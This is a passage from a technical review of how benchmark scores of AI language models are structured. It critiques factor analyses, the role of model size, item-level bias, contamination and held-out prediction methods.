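Kearns also ran a plain factor analysis with five factors. One factor accounted for 72% of the *communal variance*, the variance that the factors explain together, and had the largest loading on 15 of the 19 subtasks. Model size, measured by parameter count, explained 47% of the variation in models' values on this factor. Kearns considers the factor a proxy for size and notes that 47% is close to the most that size explains on any single subtask, but this leaves more than half of the variation in the factor unexplained. In Ilić and Gignac's study, size explained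 only 25% of the variation in the general factor.

### The structured capabilities model

Kearns proposes a *structured capabilities model* that adds size to factor analysis:

capability = w × log(size) + residual

transformed score = weighted sum of capabilities + error

Each capability has its own w. The residual allows models of the same size to differ in capability, and the error covers whatever affects only one subtask. Up to a shift and rescaling, the transformed score is log[(score − c)/(1 − score)], where c is the chance score. On a task with two options, c is 0.5, so a score of 75% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.39.

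With this model, the dominant factor disappears, and the three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the communal variance. Kearns takes this as evidence that size created the illusion of a general factor. But when he fitted the transformed scores without size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation had already split the dominant factor and adding size changed almost nothing. The factors in these models can also correlate with one another, so a general ability could still be present in those correlations.

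The next table compares the two fits to the transformed scores.

| Measure | Better if | Without size | With size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative fit index | Higher | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| Root-mean-square error of approximation | Lower | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| Akaike information criterion | Lower | 222,038 | 218,743 |
| Bayesian information criterion | Lower | 222,703 | 219,439 |

The first two measures assess how closely a statistical model reproduces the observed correlations, and both are slightly worse when size is included. One likely reason is that the structured model lets size affect a subtask only through the five capabilities. The two information criteria measure how probable a statistical model makes the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. Their improvement shows that an AI model's size helps to predict its scores, which the scaling laws had already established. It does not show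 that the general factor is only size.

Kearns describes the three largest capabilities as simple counting and parsing, semantic intuition with some reasoning, and multi-step tracking. Each starts to rise at a larger model size than the one before. Difficulty factors would produce a similar sequence, because small models fail hard subtasks whatever skill those subtasks require. The transformation would remove such factors only if all subtasks followed curves of the same shape.

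Kearns also compared his model with *observational scaling laws*, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024. These predict scores from the principal components of other benchmark scores instead of from model size. In each of 19 trials, Kearns held out one subtask and estimated the capabilities from the other 18. He then used the 80% of models that scored lowest on the held-out subtask to fit how its scores depend on the capabilities, and predicted the scores of the top 20%.

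| Method | Mean squared error, top 20% of models |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 3.561 |

The structured model had a lower error than observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but Kearns reports that the difference in average error is not statistically significant (p = 0.637). A more sensitive test, comparing the methods subtask by subtask, gives a p-value of about 0.18 from his published errors. A single subtask, Temporal sequences, accounts for 70% of the gap in average error. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of including model size, because the methods differ in other ways, such as computing the principal components from raw scores and the structured capabilities from transformed ones.

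### The general component from 2019 to 2025

Developers of leading models often keep parameter counts secret, so analysts use release date much as they use size. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Only 42% of the possible scores are available, and the main analysis uses the 19 models with scores on all of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, GPQA Diamond and the programming test HumanEval.

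The first principal component explained 90% of the variance. When Krakauer subtracted a linear trend over release date from each benchmark's scores and repeated the analysis, the first component still explained 77%. Shared progress over time therefore accounts for part of the general component but far from all of it. However, subtracting a time trend does not remove differences between models of the same period. Llama 2 70B Chat and GPT-4 both came out in 2023, but they score 0 and 58 on Krakauer's 0-to-100 index of general performance.

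Krakauer also analysed four periods separately, this time without GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Variance explained by first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

In Krakauer's interpretation, the general component was strongest while developers were all scaling up similar models, and weakened as they began to specialise in areas such as step-by-step reasoning and tool use. The last period cannot support this claim. Its first component explains 64% of the variance, but in a table of random numbers for four models and four tests, the first component would explain roughly 60% on average. The published second eigenvalue for that period, 1.88, is also too large, because the first component leaves only 1.44 for the other three eigenvalues together.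 Krakauer acknowledges that the period has too few models for a significance test, and parallel analysis did not support a second component in any of the larger groups.

The two middle periods provide better evidence. On all five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. Krakauer attributes this to real divergence between models, since each period is too short for much of a trend. The share could also have fallen because the later models were closer together in overall level. In the example of small and large models, narrowing the gap between the sizes lowered the correlation from 0.94 to 0.50, even though the relationship between the skills did not change.

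Krakauer removed the first component from the five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten correlations between the remainders were negative, with an average of −0.24. He inferred a trade-off between skills. However, the five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's average, and the remainders add up to about zero for every model. Five quantities that add up to zero and have equal variances must have an average correlation of −0.25, whether or not a trade-off exists. Only departures from that average are informative, such as the positive correlation of 0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond.

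Krakauer also found that adding one model, DeepSeek V3, rotated the first component by 6.4 degrees, and suggests that the meaning of general intelligence had changed. But the cosine of that angle, which is Tucker's congruence coefficient for the loadings before and after the addition, is 0.994, so the two components are equivalent by Urban and Bauer's threshold.

### Fine-tunes and merges counted as independent models

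Krakauer's sample is small, but even a large sample can contain much less information than its number of rows suggests. Many models on public leaderboards are fine-tunes of an existing base model or *merges*, which combine the weights of several models, and their scores often resemble those of the models they came from. Counting them as independent cases is *pseudo-replication*, a term the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert introduced in 1984 for experiments that treat repeated measurements of one unit as separate units.

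Suppose that base model A averages 60 in maths and 40 in language, while base model B averages 40 and 60. Developers make 100 fine-tunes of each, whose maths and language scores vary independently of each other around those averages with a standard deviation of 5. Maths and language then correlate at −0.80 across the 200 models, which is highly significant on any standard test. But the correlation comes entirely from the difference between the two base models, and adding fine-tunes of a third that was strong in both skills could make it positive.

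A formula from survey research estimates how much information such a sample contains. If n models fall into equal groups of m, and two models from the same group have scores that correlate at ρ, the sample is worth about

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. The Open LLM Leaderboard models that Kearns drew on have only 64 distinct architectures, or about 69 models for each. With ρ = 0.5, his 4,395 models would be worth about 126 independent ones, and with ρ = 0.9, about 71. This is only a rough guide, because one architecture can include several base models and the groups are far from equal.

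Pseudo-replication makes weak dimensions look better supported than they are. In parallel analysis with 19 tests, the largest eigenvalue of random data is about 1.1 for 4,395 independent models but about 1.8 for 126. With a more realistic sample size, Kearns might not have retained some of the smaller factors. Popular base models also have too much influence on the dimensions.

Ilić and Gignac reduced an earlier version of the leaderboard from 3,862 models to 591, using clustering and their own judgement to remove redundant ones. If an analyst knows which base model each entry came from, grouping entries into families by base model is safer than grouping them by similar scores, because removing models with similar scores changes the correlations under study. The analyst can then give each family equal weight, or estimate uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole families at random. Merged models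 are harder to handle because one model can belong to several families.

Comparing models within a family can also be useful because it isolates the effects of later training. Fine-tunes of one base model have almost the same number of parameters, so Jin and colleagues also held size nearly constant when they analysed each base model separately.

### Size as a confounder or a cause

A *confounder* is a third variable that influences two others and so creates a correlation between them. In the example of small and large models, size is a confounder if the question is whether maths and language depend on a shared ability. Comparing models of the same size correctly shows that they do not. This is the strongest reason for removing size, and it supports Kearns's warning about general factors.

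On the other reading, size contributes to real ability. A larger network can store more facts and learn more complicated procedures, and its higher scores reflect this. Removing the effect of size would then discard part of what the evaluator wants to measure. In the example, the small model that scores 35 on both tests is 5 points above its group's average on each, and the large model that scores 65 on both is 5 points below its group's average. Ranking models by these differences would put the small model ahead of the large one, although it scores 30 points lower on both tests.

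Psychologists make the same choice when they decide whether to adjust for children's age. Among children aged six to twelve, vocabulary and running speed rise together because both improve with age. IQ tests adjust for this by comparing each child with others of the same age. But a teacher choosing a book for a child needs to know how well the child reads, whether or not age explains it.

The two readings are compatible because they answer different questions. An analyst who wants to know whether two tests measure the same ability should compare models of similar size, or at least check whether the correlation holds within each size. When estimating what a model can do, the analyst should keep the effect of size in the estimate, as Kearns's structured model does by including the contribution of log(size) in each capability estimate. His claim that the general factor is illusory is about how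 the abilities are structured, so a high score on that factor can still indicate a more capable model.

Data from finished models cannot show how size affects scores. Kearns acknowledges that his model is observational and does not establish causes. Training the same kind of model at several sizes would show whether size raises all the scores, but not whether it does so through one general ability or many separate ones. That requires the test described earlier, in which a developer trains one skill and measures the others.

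### Scales based on the demands of questions

An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by measuring each model without reference to any others. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, introduced one such method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). (The first author is not the Zhou of the PSN-IRT study.) They chose 18 dimensions in advance, including logical reasoning, social understanding and knowledge of natural science, largely from research on human and animal cognition. For each dimension, they wrote a rubric for rating how much of it a question demands, from 0 to 5 or more.

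GPT-4o used these rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To estimate a model's ability on one dimension, Zhou and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. At each demand level, keep only the questions that do not demand more of any other dimension.
2. Calculate the share of these questions that the model answers correctly.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve that relates success to demand level.
4. Take the level at which the model has a 50% chance of success as its ability.

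Llama 3.1 405B has an ability score of 4.3 in natural science knowledge, based on about 3,800 questions, of which it answers 62% correctly. If the evaluator repeated the hardest questions 500 times, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability score would stay the same because its success rate at each difficulty level would not change.

ADeLe estimates each model's capabilities without using data from other models, so adding new releases or near-copies cannot change the estimate. It also gives a value to a capability that every model shares, which factor analysis would miss. The ADeLe Team argues that factor analyses of AI models disagree about the number of dimensions mainly because the populations of models change and the test batteries are narrow.

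ADeLe's estimates depend instead on other choices, such as the annotator. Five people agreed on ratings for a sample of questions, and GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at between 0.75 and 0.94, depending on the dimension. This agreement is good, but it does not show that level-4 questions are equally hard in every benchmark. Replacing some level-4 questions with harder ones that have the same rating would lower a model's estimated ability.

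Estimates also depend on the assumed shape of the fitted curve, most of all for the newest and strongest models. Some models still answer more than half of the level-5 questions correctly on certain dimensions, so their 50% point lies beyond the rated range. To make the curve fall, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and give it half of the total weight.

In the ability profiles of the 15 language models that Zhou and colleagues tested, knowledge abilities mostly rose with model size. Reasoning abilities were higher in models trained to write out their reasoning before answering, including some with only 7 billion parameters. So size seems to matter more for some abilities than for others, and a single correction for size would hide that difference. The finding is tentative because the sample comes from three model families and the sizes of several OpenAI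 models are unknown.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a separate predictor for each model, using the 18 demand ratings and a measure of how hard a question is to guess. On tasks left out of training, the predictors had an average AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.79 for a language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions. This supports the ratings as descriptions of the questions, but it is weaker evidence for the 18 abilities, because the predictors do not use them.

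One model's results cannot show whether the 18 abilities are separate in AI models. A question that demands level 4 in logic may also demand level 4 in knowledge, so failing it lowers the model's score on both. If every new model that improved in logic also improved equally in knowledge, the two scales would carry the same information about models, even if their rubrics were clearly different. To check this, an evaluator has to compare many models, and the result will again depend on which models are in the sample.

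## How questions and scoring shape the dimensions

Test results can correlate for reasons unrelated to the skills the tests were meant to measure, and a common one is a shared answer format. Suppose an AI model's score on each test loads 0.6 on general ability, 0.5 on skill in the test's subject and 0.5 on skill with its answer format. If these three factors are uncorrelated, two tests correlate at 0.36 when they share neither subject nor format, 0.61 when they share one and 0.86 when they share both.

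Suppose a battery has two written maths tests and two multiple-choice history tests. Tests of the same subject correlate at 0.86 and tests of different subjects at 0.36, so an analyst would probably name the dimensions "maths" and "history". In this example, format accounts for half of the gap between the two correlations, but the correlations would be the same if subject had no effect and format had a loading of 0.71. To separate the two effects, the battery must test each subject in each format, a design that Campbell and Fiske proposed in 1959.

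Near-copies of a question can also create a dimension. In a battery of 20 otherwise unrelated questions, five rewordings of one question that correlate at 0.8 with each other produce an eigenvalue of 4.2. With 200 models, the largest eigenvalue of random data would be about 1.7, so parallel analysis would keep the dimension.

### Six structures for one leaderboard

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines how well the correlations between questions can be explained by which benchmark each question comes from. It uses the answers of 4,287 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard to six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, IFEval, BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, the hardest MATH problems and MuSR, which tests reasoning that combines several pieces of information.

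Hardy and colleagues used *confirmatory factor analysis*, in which the analyst decides in advance which questions load on which factors and then checks how well the model reproduces the correlations. The six benchmarks contain over 20,000 questions, too many to fit at once, so the researchers drew a small random set from each benchmark, fitted six competing structures, and repeated this 400 times. In the table, RMSEA is the root-mean-square error of approximation, and a lower value means a better fit.

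| Structure | Assumption | RMSEA | Held-out AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | One factor per benchmark, all uncorrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| General factor | One factor for all questions | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | Benchmark factors correlate only through a general factor | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | Benchmark factors correlate freely | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | Each question depends on a general factor and a separate benchmark factor | 0.05 | 0.95 |
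| Correlated bifactor | As above, but the benchmark factors may correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The correlated bifactor model has the best RMSEA, 0.04, but its AUC on held-out answers is only 0.77, compared with 0.95 for the plain bifactor model. An analyst who relied on the fit index alone would choose one of the two worst predictors. Hardy and colleagues warn that flexible structures can overfit, and they use the plain bifactor model for the rest of their analysis.

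A numerical problem in estimating the models' latent values or calculating the predictions seems more likely than overfitting alone to explain the low AUCs. The correlated-factors structure has an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.94 for the hierarchical one, and its nine extra free parameters should not make that much difference when the data come from thousands of models. The two structures with freely correlated factors also have median AUCs of just 0.55 and 0.58 across the samples of questions, barely better than guessing.

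The independent-factors structure fits the data worst but predicts answers as well as the bifactor model, probably because an AI system's other maths answers are enough to predict its answer to a maths question. Predictive performance, measured by AUC, therefore gives little information about how the benchmarks relate to each other.

None of the six structures fits well by every standard. Good fit customarily requires a comparative fit index of at least 0.95, but the plain bifactor model reaches about 0.84 and the correlated one 0.89. Hardy and colleagues point out that, in human data, bifactor models tend to exaggerate the general factor and absorb violations of local independence. Nobody has established whether bifactor models do the same with data from language models.

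### Related pairs and shuffled labels

Hardy and colleagues tested local independence for each pair of questions with *modification indices*, which estimate how much the fit would improve if the unique parts of two questions could correlate. Some pairs stayed related under all six structures. Overall, the structures underestimated the relationships between questions from different benchmarks, but overestimated those between MuSR and IFEval.

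These relationships could come from an unmodelled trait, such as skill in following an answer format, or from repeated content. A modification index cannot show the cause.

Hardy and colleagues also shuffled which questions were assigned to which benchmark, keeping the number of questions per benchmark the same, and refitted the structures. The comparative fit index changed as follows.

| Structure | True labels | Shuffled labels |
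|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| General factor (uses no labels) | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Correlated factors | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Bifactor | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Correlated bifactor | 0.89 | 0.87 |

When the labels are shuffled so that they are meaningless, the bifactor model keeps nearly half of its advantage over a model with a single general factor, and the correlated bifactor model keeps about 87%. The correlated model with shuffled labels even fits better than the plain bifactor model with the true labels.

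If the six benchmark factors correlate perfectly, they merge into a second general factor shared by every question. The correlated bifactor model can therefore represent a dimension that cuts across benchmarks, regardless of how the questions are labeled. Its good fit after the labels are shuffled suggests that such a dimension exists.

Answer format may be one influence on the dimensions. Hardy and colleagues estimated how each factor depends on a model's size, training and prompting. Models prompted with a chat template, which presents the question as a turn in a conversation, have higher values on the benchmark factors for IFEval (by 1.82) and MATH (0.29), but lower values for MuSR (−1.03) and GPQA (−0.66). On this leaderboard, IFEval and MATH require written answers, whereas MuSR and GPQA are multiple choice. For six of the seven kinds of training or prompting in the analysis, the effects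 on IFEval and MATH have one sign and those on MuSR and GPQA have the other. Hardy and colleagues suggest that making models better at following instructions may weaken the flexible reasoning that MuSR requires, but an effect of answer format would produce this pattern without any trade-off in reasoning.

### Contributors and the effect of size

Hardy and colleagues also divided the variance in benchmark scores by source. Differences in benchmark difficulty account for 43%, contributors for about 9%, model architecture for 4%, and deployment choices such as chat tuning or merging for 2%. "Contributor" here means the account that submitted a model, combined with whether the model or its base model was later removed.

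Benchmark difficulty affects all models alike, so it doesn't influence an overall ranking. With difficulty removed, differences between contributors account for about 15% of the remaining variance. They explained more variance than architecture under three ways of grouping the data, but the 95% intervals overlap considerably (3% to 13% for contributors and 2% to 10% for architecture). Contributor differences are not necessarily errors, since some contributors may have better training data. Others may have trained on material close to the benchmarks, and the leaderboard's records do not distinguish the two cases.

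The effect of model size appears much more reliable for the general factor than for raw scores. Hardy and colleagues calculate reliability as

slope² / (slope² + variance of the slope)

where the slope is the gain for each tenfold increase in parameters. It is 0.53 for raw scores and 0.97 for the general factor. They caution that the two figures are not directly exchangeable. The raw slope varies across benchmarks, contributors, architectures and deployment types, and benchmarks alone account for 30% of that variation. The general factor has a single slope for all benchmarks, so this source disappears by construction. Removing it from the raw figure would raise 0.53 to about 0.62, which leaves a large gap.

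The choice of score matters most at the top of the ranking. Models' ranks on the leaderboard and on the general factor correlate at 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top tenth are also in the top tenth on the general factor. But only one of the roughly 43 models in the leaderboard's top 1% is also in the top 1% on the general factor.

### Subject labels in Humanity's Last Exam

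Hardy and colleagues could use confirmatory factor analysis because they had thousands of models and small sets of questions. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* could not, because it had only 29 models and 428 questions. Scores from 29 models can vary in at most 28 independent directions, far too few to determine the relationships among 428 questions. The estimated correlation matrix also had negative eigenvalues, which would mean that some weighted sums of questions had negative variance, so any fit index calculated from it is invalid.

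The paper instead used four simpler measures to test whether the exam's eight subject labels, such as mathematics, chemistry and humanities, match separate abilities. One measure treated each question as a point whose coordinates are the 29 models' results on that question. If the labels matched separate abilities, questions from the same subject would lie close together. Subject explained 3.5% of the variance in the first three principal components, below the 4.2% the paper had set as the threshold for evidence of separate subjects. Simulated data with only one ability gave 3.1% on average.

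By another measure, the correlations left after removing the general ability were almost the same within subjects as between them, differing by 0.016 standard deviations. Further simulations showed that the analyses would have detected clearly distinct abilities but could have missed small differences. However, the models' rankings varied across subjects somewhat more than a single ability predicts.

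These results are evidence against treating the subject scores as measures of separate capabilities. All the questions were multiple choice, so answer format could not create differences between subjects. This also means the study cannot show whether multiple-choice questions form a different dimension from short-answer questions, which make up about three quarters of the full exam.

### Questions that favour one model family

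A battery has *measurement invariance* if models with the same latent value have the same chance of passing each question, regardless of group. In factor analysis, this requires the loadings and each test's baseline score to be equal across groups. If only the loadings are equal, the analyst can study differences within each group but cannot compare the groups' averages.

A question shows *differential item functioning* if it is easier for one group of models than for another group of equal ability. A higher pass rate alone is not evidence of this, because the group may be more able. Analysts therefore compare models with similar total scores, as in this invented example.

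| Total score | Family A | Family B | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 of 10 pass | 2 of 10 pass | 2.67 |
| High | 8 of 10 pass | 6 of 10 pass | 2.67 |

At both levels, the odds of passing are 2.67 times higher for family A. Under the Rasch model, the question is ln 2.67 = 0.98 units easier for that family. The standard error is 0.72, so 40 models are too few to rule out chance even if they are independent, and models from one family rarely are.

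This comparison cannot detect an advantage that covers the whole battery. If every question were 0.98 units easier for family A, then

σ(θ − (b − 0.98)) = σ((θ + 0.98) − b)

and the family would simply appear to be 0.98 units more able. To separate the two explanations, the analyst needs *anchor* questions that are known to be fair to both families.

In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on language models. They ranked six models by their accuracy on a benchmark, asked each model every question 20 times, and flagged questions on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones by more than chance would explain. On GSM8K, they flagged 3.79% of questions with six Qwen2.5 models, 8.87% with six Qwen3 models, and 28.13% with a mixture of Llama, GLM and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models. The rule should flag at most about 5% of fair questions, so chance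 alone could explain the Qwen2.5 figure.

The jump for the mixed models is consistent with questions favouring particular families. However, Hu and colleagues did not match models by ability, so this is not a test of differential item functioning, and reversals also become more common when models are close in overall ability. The pattern does not hold on every benchmark either. For all three sets of models, the rates stayed between 4% and 8% on MATH and were around 50% or higher on GPQA.

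### Contaminated questions and wrong answer keys

Contamination, the presence of test questions in training data, is a form of differential item functioning between models that trained on a question and models that did not. Suppose 200 models have the same ability and pass each of 100 questions half the time. Half the models then train on the same 20 questions and pass those 90% of the time. Any two leaked questions now correlate at 0.19, and the 20 together produce an eigenvalue of 4.6. The largest eigenvalue in random data of this size is about 2.9, so parallel analysis would indicate a dimension even though all the models have the same ability. If the leaked questions came mostly from one subject, an analyst would probably name the dimension after it.

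*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) compares the scores of 66 older models on MMLU with those of 72 newer models on MMLU-Pro. The newer models tend to score higher, although MMLU-Pro is meant to be harder. Total scores alone don't show how much of this difference comes from real progress and how much from contamination. The paper argues that evaluators should publish models' answers to individual questions, and it offers an archive of more than 10.7 million such answers from 444 models.

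Questions written after all the models finished training can serve as anchors. If a group of models does better than others on the public questions but not on new ones of the same kind, contamination is a likely reason.

When a question's answer key is wrong, more capable models can be less likely to pass it. A method that allows negative loadings can represent this on the ability dimension. Some encoders don't allow negative weights, and a flexible one may instead use a spare dimension for the faulty questions, where weaker models score higher. Wrong keys can also help expose contamination, because a capable model that repeatedly gives the same wrong answers as the key may have memorised them.

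### Missing scores

Missing results can distort the dimensions if the analyst records them as failures. In the study of Humanity's Last Exam, 8.2% of the original responses had no readable answer, mostly because of empty outputs from DeepSeek models, failed requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro and technical faults in running two smaller models. In several models, the gaps were concentrated in particular subjects, so counting them as wrong answers could have made a software fault or a safety filter look like weakness in chemistry. The paper's main analysis included only the 29 models with at least 95% of their answers. A second analysis included 36 models and fitted the item response model without the missing answers.

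When the results come from developers' own reports, which results are missing may also depend on the scores. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) simulated a simpler problem, in which weak systems face mostly easy tests and strong ones mostly hard tests. In one case, eight security products each faced some of six attack types, and a third of the results were missing. Ranking the products by average score gave a correlation of 0.81 with the true order, while a two-parameter item response model recovered the order perfectly. Kang generated the data from that same model, so the result is a best case.

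Kang also warns that an item response model can still be biased if the gaps are not random. Selective reporting can cause this bias. Suppose a model's results vary around its ability with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logit scale, and its developer publishes only the better half. The published results then average 0.4 above the model's ability. The item response model cannot correct this, because it treats results as missing for reasons unrelated to the scores.

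Selective reporting also affects correlations. If one developer leaves out vision tests and another leaves out coding tests, the correlation between vision and coding is calculated only from the other developers' models.

### How an encoder absorbs quirks, and how to catch it

A one-dimensional item response model has to treat most of these quirks as noise. An encoder with spare dimensions can represent them, and training encourages this whenever it improves predictions. In the example with 20 leaked questions, knowing whether a model had seen them raises the log-probability of its answers by about 2.0 on average. A variational autoencoder could place the two groups at −1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, for a penalty of 0.8, so it would tend to keep the dimension.

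The wording of a question often reveals its answer format or source benchmark, so an encoder that reads the questions can learn a direction for a format and apply it to questions that no model has answered. Format skill and contamination don't necessarily get their own dimensions. Training can rotate or bend the space, so both may be mixed into an axis that also reflects a real capability.

An analyst can test the names given to an encoder's dimensions by shuffling the labels that link questions to abilities. Zhang and colleagues' encoder, for example, uses a Q-matrix to link each maths question to some of 35 abilities. An analyst could reassign the rows of the Q-matrix to random questions, retrain the encoder and compare its predictions on held-out answers with the original encoder's. If the new predictions were almost as accurate, the named abilities would have little support. It is best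 to shuffle only among questions with the same format and benchmark. Otherwise the true labels may do better merely because they also indicate format.

A more direct test is to rewrite multiple-choice questions as short-answer questions with the same content, then estimate each model's position on the dimension separately from each version. The two sets of positions should agree closely if the dimension reflects maths skill, but not if it mainly reflects skill with multiple choice. Using formats absent from the original battery makes the test stricter, since the encoder cannot have learned their quirks.

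Leaving out one benchmark at a time shows whether a dimension depends on a single source. The analyst retrains the encoder without that benchmark and checks whether the remaining results still separate the models in the same way. If a dimension disappears, it may have come from the benchmark's format, leaked questions or scoring rule, or it may reflect a real skill that no other benchmark in the battery requires. As with the TruthfulQA factor, only a second, independent test of the skill can distinguish these cases.

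## Predicting results the representation has not seen

A latent space can reproduce the results used to build it but fail to predict others, because some of its dimensions may describe noise. To check for this, analysts hide part of the response matrix, build the space from the rest and compare its predictions with the hidden results. The strength of the evidence from accurate predictions depends on which results they hid and how well a simpler method would have predicted them.

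### What the analyst can hide

| Hidden results | What the method can still use |
|---|---|
| Scattered cells | The same model's other results, and other models' results on the same item |
| New questions | The models' results on other questions, and the wording of the new ones |
| A whole benchmark | The models' results on other benchmarks |
| New models | Other models' results, and usually a few from the new model |
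| Later models | The same, but only from models released earlier |

Individual results held out from scattered cells of a score table are the easiest to predict, and predicting them well is weak evidence about structure. In Hardy and colleagues' analysis of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a model with six unrelated benchmark factors predicted held-out answers as well as a bifactor model did.

A new question has no results, so its position in the space has to come from its wording or from labels. In *IRT-Router*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a *router*, a program that decides which language model should answer each user's question, on new questions. They held out 30% of the questions in each of eight datasets. All 20 language models had answered the rest, so the test included no new models.

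Analysts who hold out a whole benchmark usually exclude it only while building the space. They then use some models' scores on the benchmark to learn how it depends on the latent variables, and predict the other models' scores. To predict scores on a benchmark that no model has been tested on, they would need descriptions of its questions, such as ADeLe's demand ratings.

The difficulty of predicting a new model's results depends on how closely it resembles the known models. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) divides the models into ten groups and holds out one group at a time, so the known models may include others from the same family as a held-out model. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, hold out whole families, such as every version of Llama.

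The test on later models is closest to what evaluators do in practice. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) predicted the scores of 27 models using only models released before each one. Helm and colleagues point out that methods that average the scores of similar models cannot predict a score higher than the best one known, so they always underestimate a model that sets a record.

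### How hidden results leak into the prediction

*Leakage* occurs when a method uses information about the hidden results to predict them. The most common cause is building the latent space from the full table and hiding results only afterwards. In a table of random numbers for 96 models and 12 tests, three principal components explain over a third of the variance in the average test. An analyst who included the target test when computing those components would appear to predict it, even though the tests are independent.

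Zhu guards against this by rebuilding the space for every prediction. Zhu drops each target benchmark in turn and divides the models into five groups, then calculates the means, standard deviations and factor loadings from four groups and uses these fixed values to place the fifth in the space. Zhu also tunes the regression's settings within the four training groups.

Near-copies are another source of leakage. Zeng and Papailiopoulos keep one row per model and one column per family of benchmarks, because a method could otherwise infer one version's score from another's. Names can also leak information. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos asked GPT-5.5 to predict hidden scores from the results of five similar models, its median error was 3.50 points with the real names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.70 without them. With names, it could draw on models' reputations and on published scores from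 its training data.

Some published error figures also include scores that the method was given. In their test on later models, Zeng and Papailiopoulos revealed some of each model's scores to the method and counted these as predictions with zero error. The median error fell from 9.20 points with one revealed score to 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. If ten of a model's 30 known scores are revealed, the reported median is at about the 25th percentile of the 20 real errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, going from five zeros to ten would lower the median from 4.83 to about 2.9 even if the predictions were no better. Most of the improvement from five to ten revealed scores may therefore come from counting the extra zeros. The improvement from one to five is larger than the added zeros can explain.

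### Principal components as a capability space

In their 2024 work on observational scaling laws, Ruan and colleagues treat principal components of benchmark scores as a *capability space*. They derive the components from the sampled models' scores on a fixed set of standard benchmarks, then fit a separate predictor for each further task. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, the second component emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming.

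Later studies have tested and loosened this approach. Kearns could not establish that capabilities estimated partly from model size predict better than these components do. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found the fixed set of benchmarks impractical, because recent models have almost never taken all of it. Their own method, BenchPress, accepts whatever scores a model has. It takes the logit of percentage scores, standardises each benchmark, and fits

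score = overall level + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

where u₁ and u₂ belong to the model and v₁ and v₂ to the benchmark. They applied it to 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the scores available. When they hid half of each model's known scores, the median error was 4.63 points. Different evaluation software can shift a score on the same benchmark by more than five points, so a much smaller error may be out of reach on these data.

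A standard low-rank method had its lowest held-out error with two components, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos conclude that two numbers largely determine a model's scores. BenchPress itself uses three numbers per model, two components and an offset.

They interpret the first component as general capability and the second as a contrast between domains, with coding and long-document tests at one end and competition maths and web-search tests at the other. But four of the five models at the coding end are versions of Claude, so the second component may overlap with Epoch AI's Claudiness. The coding end also has older benchmarks such as MBPP+, while the maths end has contests from 2026, so benchmark age may also contribute. The component can improve predictions under any of these interpretations.

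### Two tests that disagree

Zhu fixed hypotheses and thresholds before testing whether extra dimensions are worth having. The data come from a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. A coverage rule left 421 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning or effort setting, and 96 of these had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid or practical work: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench v2.1 (command-line tasks), τ³-Banking (banking workflows) and τ²-Bench (tool use).

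The structural results favour a single dimension. The first eigenvalue is 9.53 out of a total of 12, far above 1.79, the 95th percentile for random data. The second is 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Parallel analysis, Kaiser's rule and the scree plot all indicate one factor, although an information criterion selects four.

A single factor accounts for all the common variance by definition, so Zhu extracted three to measure how dominant the first one is. The first factor accounts for 74.5% of the common variance, and release date explains about half of the variation in models' values on it (R² = 0.505). After Zhu subtracted a linear date trend from every benchmark, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%. Zhu had planned for a fall of at least 15 percentage points and reports the actual fall of 14.9 as a failed prediction. The 95% interval for the fall runs from −5.3 to 32.7, too wide to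 determine whether the prediction was right.

The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own, because parallel analysis still kept only one factor after the date adjustment. In the three-factor version, all four economic benchmarks load at 0.50 or more on the same factor, but so do AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test (0.69), and Terminal-Bench Hard (0.82). Both load higher than the two τ benchmarks, so even this factor is not specifically economic.

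Zhu tested prediction by hiding each of the four economic benchmarks in turn and predicting it from the other eleven benchmarks. The errors below are in standard deviations of the hidden benchmark, averaged over the four.

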